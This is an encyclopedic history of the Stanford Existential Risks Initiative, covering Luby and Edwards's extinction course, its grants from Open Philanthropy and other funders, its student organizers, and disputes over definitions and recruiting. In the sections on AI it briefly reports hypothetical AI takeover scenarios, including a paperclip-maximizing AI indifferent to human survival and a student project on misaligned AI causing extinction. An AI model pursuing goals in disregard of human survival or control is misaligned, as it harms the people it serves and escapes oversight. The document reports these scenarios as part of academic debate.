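# The Founding and Early History of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

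## The course on human extinction and the two professors who taught it

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a collaboration of Stanford University faculty and students working on risks that could end human civilization or permanently cripple it. It launched on 15 May 2020, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reported five days later. SERI grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction", a first-year course that the physician Stephen Luby and the historian Paul Edwards had taught since 2019. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, also traces SERI to the two professors' collaboration.

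An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Luby described the second possibility to The Stanford Daily as a world that has lost all its science and art, where most people can no longer read and there is "no hope of recovery". The term global catastrophic risk (GCR) is usually broader, covering risks of very great harm worldwide, including disasters from which humanity would recover. Usage around SERI was looser. In its report on SERI's launch, The Stanford Daily defined GCRs as threats to destroy civilization or drive humanity extinct, which is close to the definition of existential risks.

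SERI's history also involves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to a July 2023 Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, EA first urged graduates to take high-paying jobs and give money to causes such as mosquito nets. Over time, the movement gave less priority to global poverty and more to the danger of runaway artificial intelligence (AI). Open Philanthropy began to prioritize existential risks from AI in 2016. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021) dates the grantmaker's first support for SERI to December 2019.

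### A physician and a historian

Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, near an air command base that he considered especially vulnerable to Soviet missiles. This got him thinking about human extinction, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). He studied philosophy at Creighton University but turned to medicine, having seen few practical careers in philosophy, as he recalled in The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stephen Luby, winner of Stanford's highest teaching award* (2025). In Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020), he said his worry about existential risks led him, in medical school, toward infectious disease and global public health.

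Luby trained in epidemiology at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and later worked there on diarrheal disease, a leading killer of children in poor countries. According to *Stephen P. Luby*, his biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he also spent five years running an epidemiology unit in Karachi and eight years in Bangladesh, where he directed a center for communicable diseases and headed the CDC's country office. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2012, after both postings, according to Stanford University's *Stephen Luby*. The 2025 newspaper profile mistakenly places his years in Asia after his arrival at Stanford.

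Edwards came to the subject through computers. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists among his first publications a 1985 article in *The Nation* on whether the Pentagon's planned "intelligent weapons" were feasible, and a 1986 essay on the politics of artificial intelligence. *The Closed World* (1996) is about how computers, military strategy and the cognitive sciences shaped one another during the Cold War. He then moved to climate. *A Vast Machine* (2010), a history of the data networks and computer models scientists used to understand the global climate, won prizes from historians of technology and from meteorologists.

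Climate science and nuclear weapons research overlap. Nuclear winter, for example, is a prediction about climate, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Edwards published an article on the two fields' shared history in 2012. He taught at Stanford in the 1990s before moving to the University of Michigan, and returned in 2017 as a fellow at CISAC, according to CISAC's *Paul N. Edwards*. From 2018 to 2021 he was one of 234 lead authors of the physical science volume of the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, according to his Stanford profile, *Paul Edwards*.

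### The email to Ann Arbor

Luby had the idea for the course. He told Stanford News that a university that trains future leaders ought to offer a class teaching that these risks deserve to be taken seriously. He needed a partner and wrote to Edwards, whom he had never met, asking, "Do you want to teach a course on preventing human extinction?" Edwards remembered receiving the message just after Stanford hired him, while he was still in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Edwards knew nothing about Luby and accepted within half an hour.

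The accounts differ on when Luby approached Edwards. The Stanford Daily puts it in the summer of 2017, while the Washington Post says Edwards jumped at the chance to help develop the class in 2018. The earlier date fits better with Edwards's own memory, since his Stanford appointment began in 2017. The Post may have meant the year the two men planned the course, in which case both dates could be right.

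Luby gave a public lecture on human extinction shortly before the course for first-year students began. Meetup's event listing, *Can We Avert Imminent Human Extinction?* (2019), dates the lecture to 13 February 2019. He saw three possible outcomes for humanity by 2100: extinction, a collapse that only some people survive, or a thriving society. His charts showed population, technology and environmental damage staying flat for most of history and then rising sharply. According to Stanford University's *What's likely to cause human extinction*, he thought universities were unusually well placed to respond because they have many kinds of expertise and a steady supply of young people with new ideas. In his view, governments think short-term, non-government organizations lack money and corporations have no incentive to protect humanity.

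### How THINK 65 worked

The course, THINK 65, was part of Thinking Matters, Stanford's first-year program in critical reasoning. Stanford News reported that Luby and Edwards expected about 40 students in spring 2019 and got almost 100. Enrollment was about 100 again the next year. The course counted toward two of Stanford's breadth requirements, which may have attracted some students.

*Preventing Human Extinction*, the spring 2020 syllabus by Edwards and Luby (2020), is the fullest account of the course's content. Students attended two 50-minute lectures a week, by then over Zoom, and two discussion sections led by one of five teaching fellows. The stated subject was how human extinction or near-extinction could plausibly happen within the next 100 years.

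| Week | Subject | Lecturer | Among the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existential threats; "wicked problems", which have no easy or permanent solution | Both | An essay on millennial responses to apocalyptic threats |
| 2 | Natural pandemics and synthetic biology | Luby | A news report on researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 |
| 3 | Nuclear war, nuclear winter and arms control | Edwards | A timeline of near-accidents; a Ray Bradbury story |
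| 4 | Climate change and other environmental limits | Edwards | A summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming |
| 5–6 | Artificial intelligence; cognitive biases and forecasting | Luby, with Edwards on forecasting | Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*; Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* |
| 7 | Complex systems and "silver buckshot" | Edwards | A ranking of climate solutions |
| 8–9 | Whether to prevent extinction, and how | Luby, with Edwards on resilience | Jason Matheny on reducing the risk of extinction; Elinor Ostrom on collective action |
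| 10 | Fiction; personal pathways | Michaela Bronstein; both | Stories by Margaret Atwood and David Mitchell |

Only about half of the course dealt with the threats themselves. Much of the rest concerned why people fail to act on them. Availability bias, for example, is the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes readily to mind. Nobody has lived through a nuclear winter, so people underrate the danger however good the evidence is. Luby doubted that peer-reviewed papers could fix this, and he and Edwards assigned fiction to give students something to picture. They also covered people's tendency toward optimism and short-term thinking.

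The professors taught students to look for "silver buckshot" rather than a silver bullet. Luby told Stanford News that most popular films are about heroes, while these problems are deep and social and call for many partial measures at once. The syllabus paired this idea with a search for interventions that are easy to begin and hard to reverse. In week 8, Luby took up the philosophical question of whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner rather than later.

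Written work on a single term-long project made up 60 percent of the grade. Each student wrote an annotated bibliography, an essay on a pathway to extinction and the obstacles to averting it, a revised outline and a final paper. In 2020, one student, Henry Bradley, worked on nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another, Zixian Ma, examined how a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with human interests, could cause extinction. Edwards said the two professors deliberately never discussed a problem without also discussing possible solutions.

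COVID-19 arrived before the course ran a second time. Luby and Edwards added discussion of pandemics but did not treat this one as an extinction risk. Luby counted a disaster as one only if it would leave humanity with no hope of recovery, and COVID-19 plainly would not. Both thought an engineered disease was a more likely existential threat. Edwards also drew a lesson for climate policy from the pandemic. He wrote to The Stanford Daily that lockdown had changed the behavior of much of the world, but global carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by only 5 to 8 percent. This suggested to him that deep cuts would have to come from changes in infrastructure.

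Besides SERI, the class led to a new concentration, Catastrophic Risks and Solutions, in Stanford's Program in Science, Technology and Society (STS), which Edwards directed. The concentration is broader than the course and includes regional disasters such as a large Bay Area earthquake. The course is still running, now as COLLEGE 107. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* names both men as its teachers, but the 2026–27 listing in Stanford University's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* names only Luby.

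### Where the teachers differed on AI

Edwards had the longer history with AI, having written about its military uses since the 1980s, but Luby gave the AI lectures in 2020. The first covered the risks of existing, narrow systems, with readings on autonomous weapons and on China's AI ambitions as a challenge to democracy. The second covered superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities. One of its listed points was that people might have little opportunity to learn from experience with such a system.

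Edwards had expected the students to focus on AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and weapons that select and kill targets without human intervention, problems he called "ultraserious". According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint of the 2023 report, he found that some cared more about an AI as capable as humans destroying humanity. Ma's project reflects that concern. Vinjai Vale, who took the course as a freshman and credited it with his interest in AI's technical and regulatory problems, may be another example.

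Luby had taken the larger danger seriously from the start. In his February 2019 lecture he argued that an AI could threaten humanity just by being competent, without turning evil. His example was a machine instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, with no concern for human survival, which might convert all living matter into paperclips. By July 2023 he had rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent. The Post's reporter judged that he "seems to find these arguments persuasive", and the change to his teaching supports that reading. Luby said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

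Edwards was more skeptical in the same report. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered, "Not happening." He said there were too many humans in the loop, and there would be for 20 or 30 years. This objection does not fully answer Luby's argument. The paperclip example is about motives and is meant to show that indifference can be as deadly as malice, while Edwards was denying that a machine would get the means to act on any goal. Even on that point they could both be right, since Luby's lecture looked ahead to 2100 and Edwards's prediction reached only to about the middle of the century.

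Edwards also distrusted the way the ideas circulated. Much of the writing on AI risk appeared on online forums, where writers revised their posts in response to comments. He enjoyed reading it but thought it bypassed vetting by academic experts, and he spoke of an "alternate universe" that cut the academic world out. His objection fits his career, which he has spent studying how climate scientists build reliable knowledge. It concerns how far to trust the arguments and leaves open whether they are correct. He still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI, but ChatGPT and the rapid release of other models had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

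Both men returned to the subject in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an interview published in 2024 about SERI's conference of the previous spring. Edwards had asked at the conference whether climate change was ungovernable, and he concluded that existing institutions would probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming. He argued that AI and social media were already amplifying climate denial. Luby, summarizing a session that others had led, said that workers might fall behind new technology and that AI systems distort reality and manipulate behavior. Neither ranked AI against the other threats.

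## The first grants and the place within Stanford

Luby told The Stanford Daily that after THINK 65 first ran in spring 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy approached him and someone from the effective altruism (EA) movement, "maybe Kuhan", approached both of the course's professors. Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford EA, the movement's campus student group. The two approaches were apparently separate, since the newspaper updated its article two days later to clarify that Jeyapragasan had not linked the professors to the funding. Luby said that in these conversations they began to think about how to build skills among students who took catastrophic risks seriously.

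Open Philanthropy made its first grant that December. Smaller amounts followed from a grant round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran for wealthy donors and from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. SFF published the round's results in its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), and the Long-Term Future Fund described its support in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report. Some of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps university research groups with spending and operations.

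| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student research and a speaker series |
| Second half of 2020 | Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, through SFF's grant round | Stanford University | $125,000 | General support of SERI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | SERI | $1,500,000 over two years | Student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support |
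| March 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for SERI's summer research fellowship |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | SERI, through BERI | $60,000 | General support |

### What the money paid for

The first grant went to the university. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* names Luby, Edwards and their course but doesn't mention an initiative, and it describes the money as a way for the two men to expand their existing work. Open Philanthropy had previously supported CISAC, where both were fellows, so it was already familiar with the center.

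By its launch in May 2020, SERI was offering undergraduates $7,500 each for summer projects. The Stanford Daily reported that Open Philanthropy would fund 10 to 20 of them, at a cost of $75,000 to $150,000. If the money came from the December grant, the stipends used 30 to 60 percent of it and left $100,000 to $175,000 for speakers and everything else. The newspaper also reported that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. That seems inconsistent with its description of "scores" of applications, because even 100 stipends would have cost only $750,000. Either there were several hundred applicants or the figure of "millions" was imprecise.

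Open Philanthropy's first grant to SERI, $250,000, came five months before the launch. The second, $1.5 million, came in January 2021, eight months after the launch, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. It provided $750,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy added career development and faculty support to what it would fund. The Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News says that Open Philanthropy awarded Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI, but most of that money came after the launch.

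The date of the $210,000 grant for summer stipends is less certain. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* gives May 2021, but March is more likely, because the grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, referred to its "March 2021 support" in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, when it gave the program another $400,000. At the 2020 rate, $210,000 would have paid for 28 students. Jeyapragasan put the 2021 program at 70 people in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), so the program must have had other funding, paid smaller stipends or included unpaid participants.

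Open Philanthropy also agreed to reimburse SERI up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, to hand out at its conference. Open Philanthropy later gave $630,000 for general support.

### The smaller donors

The $125,000 came from two donors through a process run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn, a founder of Skype, provided $69,000, and McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, provided $56,000. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on SERI (2022) credits the money to SFF instead of the donors. Six "recommenders" estimated how much good additional money would do at each organization, and the donors decided how much weight to give each recommender. The process favored organizations that at least one recommender was excited about, so not all six were necessarily enthusiastic about SERI. Any recommender could have vetoed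 SERI's endorsement, but none did. SFF published these sums as recommendations and warned that practical difficulties might stop some grants from going ahead.

Ozzie Gooen, who assessed SERI for the Long-Term Future Fund, explained that universities tend not to fund many useful things, and he thought the most prestigious ones sometimes had the most restrictive rules. A Stanford program would therefore want money at BERI, in Berkeley, which could pay for those things. The $60,000 was to cover about a year of stipends and support for researchers, seed grants to graduate students, a spring conference, future courses and some of BERI's own costs. Gooen called the grant "a fairly easy bet". He had asked a few people close to Stanford's EA community about SERI and received glowing reviews, though people that close to the program are likely to think well of it.

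Open Philanthropy and BERI both wanted SERI to have a wider range of funders. Gooen wondered whether his fund would really provide that, since it could easily defer to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money. The funders had people in common. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy. According to Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building Team* (2022), Bergal joined that team in 2021, and Zabel, who led it, was the investigator for Open Philanthropy's SERI grants. Oliver Habryka was both a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and one of SFF's six recommenders. Open Philanthropy provided $1.96 million of the $2.145 million in the table, or about 91 percent.

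### A program within a center within an institute

SERI is a program of CISAC, and CISAC is one of several research centers in the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). This explains why The Stanford Daily named FSI as SERI's host while Founders Pledge named CISAC.

CISAC had also begun with an undergraduate course. In 1970, during the Vietnam War, the political scientist John Lewis, the lawyer John Barton and the physicist Pief Panofsky organized one on arms control and disarmament. Their program taught the subject for 13 years before Stanford formally established the center in May 1983, according to a talk on CISAC's history. The center has had two directors ever since, one from the natural sciences and one from the social sciences. A program run by a physician and a historian fitted that pattern well. Reducing nuclear danger had been one of CISAC's main goals from the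 beginning, and the center had since taken on terrorism, biosecurity and digital technology. Three of the four threats in THINK 65 (nuclear war, pandemics and AI) were therefore close to work it already did.

The Stanford Daily described SERI as an alliance of four groups. CISAC housed SERI and provided much of the security expertise. STS offered a place in the curriculum, where SERI hoped to tie its activities to the new concentration in Catastrophic Risks and Solutions. The newspaper did not describe what Stanford Global Health contributed, but the obvious link is Luby, who made his career in global health. His research group, the Luby Lab, still lists SERI as a partner.

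The local EA community supplied labor. Jeyapragasan helped design the summer program, and in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* he wrote that Stanford EA's organizers had started SERI and run most of its programming. He also had his own grant to build up the student group while he finished a master's degree, and he estimated that he spent about 40 hours a week on EA work. Even so, he thought SERI would have been impossible without the faculty directors, who had positions at Stanford, and Open Philanthropy, which had the money.

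### Prestige without a salary

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, appraised SERI some time after its April 2021 conference and recommended it to donors. It thought CISAC and Stanford gave the very young organization credibility, access to talented people and the ability to bring experts together. CISAC's links to government were part of the appeal. Colin Kahl, until recently one of its directors, had become US undersecretary of defense for policy, and Condoleezza Rice had started her career with a CISAC fellowship.

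The appraisal cited the conference's speakers as evidence of SERI's drawing power. They included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty. Both are also listed in the program of CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*, which identifies Gottemoeller as a member of CISAC. Russell, who is at Berkeley, is therefore better evidence that SERI could attract people from outside Stanford, while Gottemoeller's participation shows the benefit of having such colleagues nearby.

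SERI's directors had unequal job security at Stanford. Luby was a professor of medicine. Edwards directed STS, held a William J. Perry fellowship and was an emeritus professor at Michigan, but he had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts supported his work. Founders Pledge told donors that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary. CISAC was seeking about the same amount for a postdoctoral fellow, who would study existential risks and teach one or two undergraduate courses.

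Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million grant in January 2021 already included faculty support, so the appeal suggests that the grant had not secured funding for Edwards's position. Edwards, one of the two people responsible for SERI's academic direction, needed outside donors to keep his job. This doesn't show that a donor influenced what he taught, and his public doubts about AI takeover suggest that he felt free to disagree with the movement that provided much of the money.

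The tie to Stanford's Program in Science, Technology, and Society (STS) also depended on Edwards. In November 2025, the program's *The Wire* (2025) announced that he was retiring from Stanford for a position in Johannesburg and that the historian Thomas Mullaney would take over STS in January 2026. Edwards's retirement is probably why the 2026–27 listing for the extinction course names only Luby as a teacher.

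### The case for giving

Founders Pledge recommended SERI partly because few organizations worked on existential risks. A donation might help a small program become influential, rather than add a little to an established institute's large budget. The other main argument was that if SERI persuaded students to spend even part of their careers on these risks, some of them might become leading scholars or policymakers.

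Founders Pledge also expected effects beyond Stanford, because administrators at elite universities watch what their peers do and a successful initiative at one could lead to others elsewhere. Some early support for this came in August 2021, when *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* credited SERI with inspiring a similar initiative at Cambridge and another about to start at Harvard and MIT. Jeyapragasan was an organizer, however, and so not a neutral judge.

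Another argument was that a prestigious fellowship at Stanford might make very applied work a safer choice for philosophers' academic careers. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves had observed that philosophers tend to regard such work as intellectually undemanding, which leads doctoral students to put it off.

The appraisal acknowledged that SERI had no long track record and might be a riskier choice than an older institute. It added that an undergraduate SERI influenced might not be in a position to do much good for many years, and that by then SERI would be only one of many influences on that person's career. These are serious problems for a recommendation based mainly on training students, because a donor could fund the program for years without learning whether it worked.

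Founders Pledge's appraisal was not independent of Open Philanthropy, SERI's largest funder. It relied on Open Philanthropy's research and counted Open Philanthropy's support as a reason to trust SERI, so donors who read it were largely getting the funder's view again. Founders Pledge disclosed that it had also received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

### Did donors steer students toward AI?

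The 2023 Washington Post report described SERI as part of a much larger effort. It reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to fight rogue AI, and that wealthy technology donors were recruiting elite students to put that danger ahead of others. Some critics thought this came at the expense of people AI was already harming. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, said, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists pointed to racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and to models trained on artists' work without payment.

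Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied in the same report, which the Anchorage Daily News carried. He agreed that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but argued that both these harms and the theoretical dangers came from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the theoretical dangers because others neglected them, partly because those dangers seemed speculative. Pandemics had also seemed theoretical, he said, until the coronavirus arrived. This is a reasonable defense of working on AI risk, but it does not address the complaint that a funder with a strong view was paying to shape what students chose to work on.

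Open Philanthropy wanted to shape careers. Zabel wrote in 2022 that her team aimed to increase the number of people ready to work on projects such as reducing existential risk. She hoped to fund AI safety groups at universities, among other things. In a footnote, she acknowledged that her team sometimes had different reasons for supporting a project than the people running it. She did not name SERI there, but the distinction could easily apply to a course whose teachers ranked the threats differently.

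There is much less evidence that the early SERI grants pushed students toward AI in particular. Their stated purpose was education about global catastrophic risks in general. The Stanford Daily reported that climate change was the most common subject among the first summer applications, which also covered nuclear policy and bioengineering. Students who cared most about AI could have become interested through the EA movement or the course itself. By 2023, however, SERI was sponsoring a student group devoted to AI safety.

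Stanford's faculty were also becoming more interested. Edwards told the Post that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a class on AI alignment in the computer science department. He said it would be "a regular Stanford class" rather than one run by students or outside experts.

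## The student organizers, the launch and the mission statement

For several years before SERI, Jake McKinnon was in effect the only organizer of Stanford EA, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*. The group held poorly attended weekly discussions and an occasional talk, and it gained no new committed members for a few years. In 2019 McKinnon began looking for successors and spent many hours with a few newer members, including Jeyapragasan. In a comment on the post, McKinnon wrote that waiting until the last year before graduation to look for successors was "my single biggest college regret".

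Jeyapragasan had entered Stanford in 2015 planning to become a doctor. After his first year he searched online for the most impactful careers and found 80,000 Hours, an EA organization that gives career advice. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled going to a few Stanford EA meetings and feeling out of place. The discussions moved quickly, and he didn't yet know what an RCT (randomized controlled trial) was. The meetings were also on Sunday afternoons, when he often had homework due the next day. He stayed on the edge of the group for about three years.

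That changed in 2019, when he attended a retreat for group organizers because another Stanford member couldn't go. He learned there that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports local EA groups, offered Community Building Grants to organizers. He had planned to work as a teaching assistant during his master's degree but applied for a grant instead. From September 2019, the grant paid him for 20 hours a week, about half the time he estimated he spent on EA. He later thought that 10 to 20 hours would have been enough for the most valuable work, which was running a good introductory fellowship and talking to promising members one on one.

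The fellowship was a course of readings and weekly discussions. At first, Jeyapragasan put all 15 to 20 participants in one discussion, with catered food. Only one became more involved afterward, largely because of a friendship with an organizer. Jeyapragasan then switched to groups of two to five participants per organizer. After that, 5 to 10 Stanford participants regularly wanted to do more, and one to three each quarter became highly engaged organizers. The smaller groups probably helped, but they may not explain the whole improvement, because Stanford EA was also advertising more and adding other programs.

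He opens his post by claiming that a year of work made Stanford EA one of the largest EA groups in the world. In a reply to a reader, he clarified that much of the growth came in the second year, 2020–21. The first year had mostly produced 5 to 10 highly dedicated organizers and SERI itself. The student group behind the launch in May 2020 was therefore still small.

Much of the later growth happened online. Around the end of 2020, Jeyapragasan, writing as kuhanj, reported in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* that Stanford EA had about twice as many active organizers and twice as much weekly programming as before the pandemic. The group had opened its fellowship to people everywhere, and 300 took part in one term. But turnout at the weekly discussions remained poor, and many members skipped the one-on-one conversations they had signed up for. He also warned other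 organizers that his grant gave Stanford an advantage most groups lacked.

### Who founded SERI?

Published accounts differ on who founded SERI. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Jeyapragasan and other members of the group. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* describes Luby as a cofounder, while Founders Pledge traces SERI to the two professors' course. The description of Open Philanthropy's January 2021 grant names Luby and Edwards but no students, although SERI staff reviewed it before publication.

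Luby's "maybe Kuhan" would be an odd way to remember Jeyapragasan if he was the main founder, but Luby may have been in touch with several students. On 22 May, The Stanford Daily updated its article to clarify that Jeyapragasan had helped design SERI with others, evidently because the first version had given him too much credit. The updated article calls him a "student collaborator" and says he led some of the work on the summer program.

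These accounts are compatible if different people did different parts of founding SERI. Luby and Edwards had the course and the standing to receive a grant. Open Philanthropy's December 2019 grant was for student research and a speaker series, the same two activities SERI announced at its launch. So SERI's basic plan existed about three months into Jeyapragasan's paid organizing, although he may have helped shape it. The students then did much of the work of turning it into programs.

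SERI is best described as a joint creation of the professors and the students, made possible by Open Philanthropy. Jeyapragasan gives a similar account, sharing the credit with both. Stanford EA's shorter version leaves out the professors, but its exact wording shouldn't carry much weight because the page still has placeholder entries for people called "Alumni Name".

It is unclear who the other student founders were. Stanford EA names only Jeyapragasan, and he refers to a team in his own post. He mentions an organizer called Oliver, but for work on the 2021 summer program, after SERI had started. McKinnon recruited Jeyapragasan into organizing, but none of these accounts calls McKinnon a founder of SERI.

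SERI and Stanford EA continued to overlap after the launch. Writing as kuhanj, Jeyapragasan listed reading groups on *The Precipice* and AI safety among Stanford EA's activities, along with a biosecurity group that grew out of an online social with Cambridge's EA group. Founders Pledge lists reading groups on the same three subjects as SERI activities, including a biosecurity group run with Cambridge.

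### The launch in May 2020

Some of SERI's plans were still unsettled when it launched. Applicants for the summer program had to find a mentor and write a project proposal. Those not accepted could do part-time projects or attend the speaker series, which would feature the program's mentors and Stanford professors. SERI also hoped to work with outside organizations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, headed by former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz. The Stanford Daily corrected its coverage to say that the Nuclear Threat Initiative was not based at MIT and that a visit by Toby Ord was not yet definite.

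Jeyapragasan presented SERI as a natural extension of EA. He told The Stanford Daily that many people in the movement wanted the future to go well, which meant preventing catastrophes that would end civilization for good. He was also optimistic, saying that humanity had done "a pretty miraculous job" on poverty and education and might eventually eliminate existential risk, or at least the part that humans cause.

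The faculty had a practical reason to encourage hope. In a message that Founders Pledge published for donors, SERI described students so aware of the threats that they risked "being paralyzed by hopelessness". In the professors' experience, students responded with energy when a class analyzed the risks clearly and looked for solutions.

### The mission statement, clause by clause

SERI's mission statement describes it as a collaboration between Stanford faculty and students dedicated to mitigating global catastrophic risks. Its immediate goal is to engage students and professors so that they produce "meaningful work aiming to preserve the future of humanity". SERI therefore aimed to reduce the risks indirectly, through the people it trained.

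The statement lists four means: skills, knowledge, networking and professional pathways. A student could take all four into a career. The statement sets no target for research or policy and doesn't define "meaningful work", so it is hard to tell whether SERI is succeeding.

The audience is members of the Stanford community interested in reducing global catastrophic risks. SERI soon broadened beyond this group. After the April 2021 conference, Founders Pledge described it as an effort to bring together students and faculty "at Stanford and beyond".

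The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Our mission* (2020) lists the four threats as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, uncontrolled deployment of AI and massive environmental degradation. THINK 65 covered four similar threats, but the course included natural as well as artificial plagues, and its usual label for the environmental threat was climate change, which is narrower than environmental degradation.

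The Luby Lab now describes SERI in yet another way, as promoting academic scholarship to prevent "existential risks", with no mention of careers. The description includes pandemics in general as well as bioterrorism. It doesn't name AI, although "catastrophic accidents/misuse" may be meant to cover it.

### Was COVID-19 a global catastrophic risk?

Like The Stanford Daily's launch report, the mission statement counted only risks of civilizational collapse or extinction as global catastrophic risks. MichaelA, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, found this narrow use of the term confusing, though he had a good impression of CISAC and expected SERI to do valuable work.

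One of MichaelA's examples of a global catastrophe that isn't existential was a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people without causing civilization to collapse. But an existential catastrophe might involve no sudden disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a future in which progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below what technology could achieve, and he counts this permanent loss of potential as an existential catastrophe.

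SERI's definition also differs slightly from the usual definition of existential risk because it doesn't require the collapse to be permanent. The table applies the three definitions to several cases.

| Case | GCR in the broad sense | GCR as SERI defined it | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Plausibly | No | No |
| A pandemic that kills hundreds of millions without a collapse | Yes | No | No |
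| A worldwide collapse, then recovery | Yes | Yes | No |
| A worldwide collapse without recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Progress that levels off for good | Not in the standard sense | No | Yes, for Bostrom |

COVID-19 was the obvious test case in May 2020. Luby left it off the course's list of threats because humanity would recover from it. That is a good reason to deny that it was an existential risk, but whether it was a GCR in the broad sense depends on how much worldwide harm is enough to count. COVID-19 killed far fewer people than the pandemic in MichaelA's example, but it killed millions and disrupted life almost everywhere, so it plausibly qualifies.

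The course compared COVID-19 with worse epidemics, including the bubonic plague, which emptied whole cities in medieval Europe, and the diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas. These epidemics are also hard to classify under SERI's definition because they destroyed or crippled particular societies, but humanity as a whole recovered.

The confusion probably did little practical harm, since SERI listed the four threats it cared about, and all of them could plausibly end civilization. But a student who wanted to work on, say, ordinary pandemic preparedness might have had to guess whether the subject qualified. Scholars also disagree about key terms. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, divides the field into several "waves" that differ partly in how they define them.

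### Were the students looking for converts?

SERI drew many of its early organizers from Stanford EA, which recruited openly. In his 2021 post, *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Jeyapragasan told other organizers to "advertise aggressively". He suggested judging a group by how many members were highly engaged with EA and planning careers around doing the most good. He estimated that Stanford EA had taken about 10 people from knowing little about EA to being "super dedicated" to careers guided by it.

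Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him about the dangers of this approach in the 2022 interview. A recent forum post, "Bad omens in current community building", had warned that groups that count committed members start to think about converting people instead of informing them. The post suggested that this put some people off, possibly including some of the best.

Jeyapragasan agreed with much of the criticism. He said the wish to recruit as many people as possible was understandable, because students with classes and jobs have little time to study difficult arguments and a large group is more exciting to run. But he thought organizers should be honest about how much they knew, and should admit when they couldn't answer an objection and suggest further reading. He wanted members to work out for themselves how to do the most good, and disliked the idea of organizers saying whatever would get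 people to work on a chosen problem. He still thought presentation mattered, because the truth of an argument is only part of what changes people's minds.

This is good advice for a conversation with a new student, but an organizer who judges a group by its number of committed members still has a reason to push for commitment, even when trying to be honest. Jeyapragasan himself had recommended judging groups this way only a year earlier.

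He admitted trying to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact", with too much outreach and too many big programs. He regretted that this had come at the expense of the group's most engaged members, whereas the forum post expressed more concern about the people who had left.

Social life added to the pressure. Jeyapragasan recommended daily group meals and wrote that living with other organizers had been incredible for him but was not always a good idea. A co-founder of 80,000 Hours replied that it made him "a bit uneasy". He worried about romantic complications and members losing their friends outside the movement.

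The criticism grew as student groups turned to AI. According to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, critics thought the AI safety movement's claims could sound more like religion than research. Before joining Stanford EA, the student Gabriel Mukobi had cared mainly about animal welfare and found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022, the warnings seemed prescient to him.

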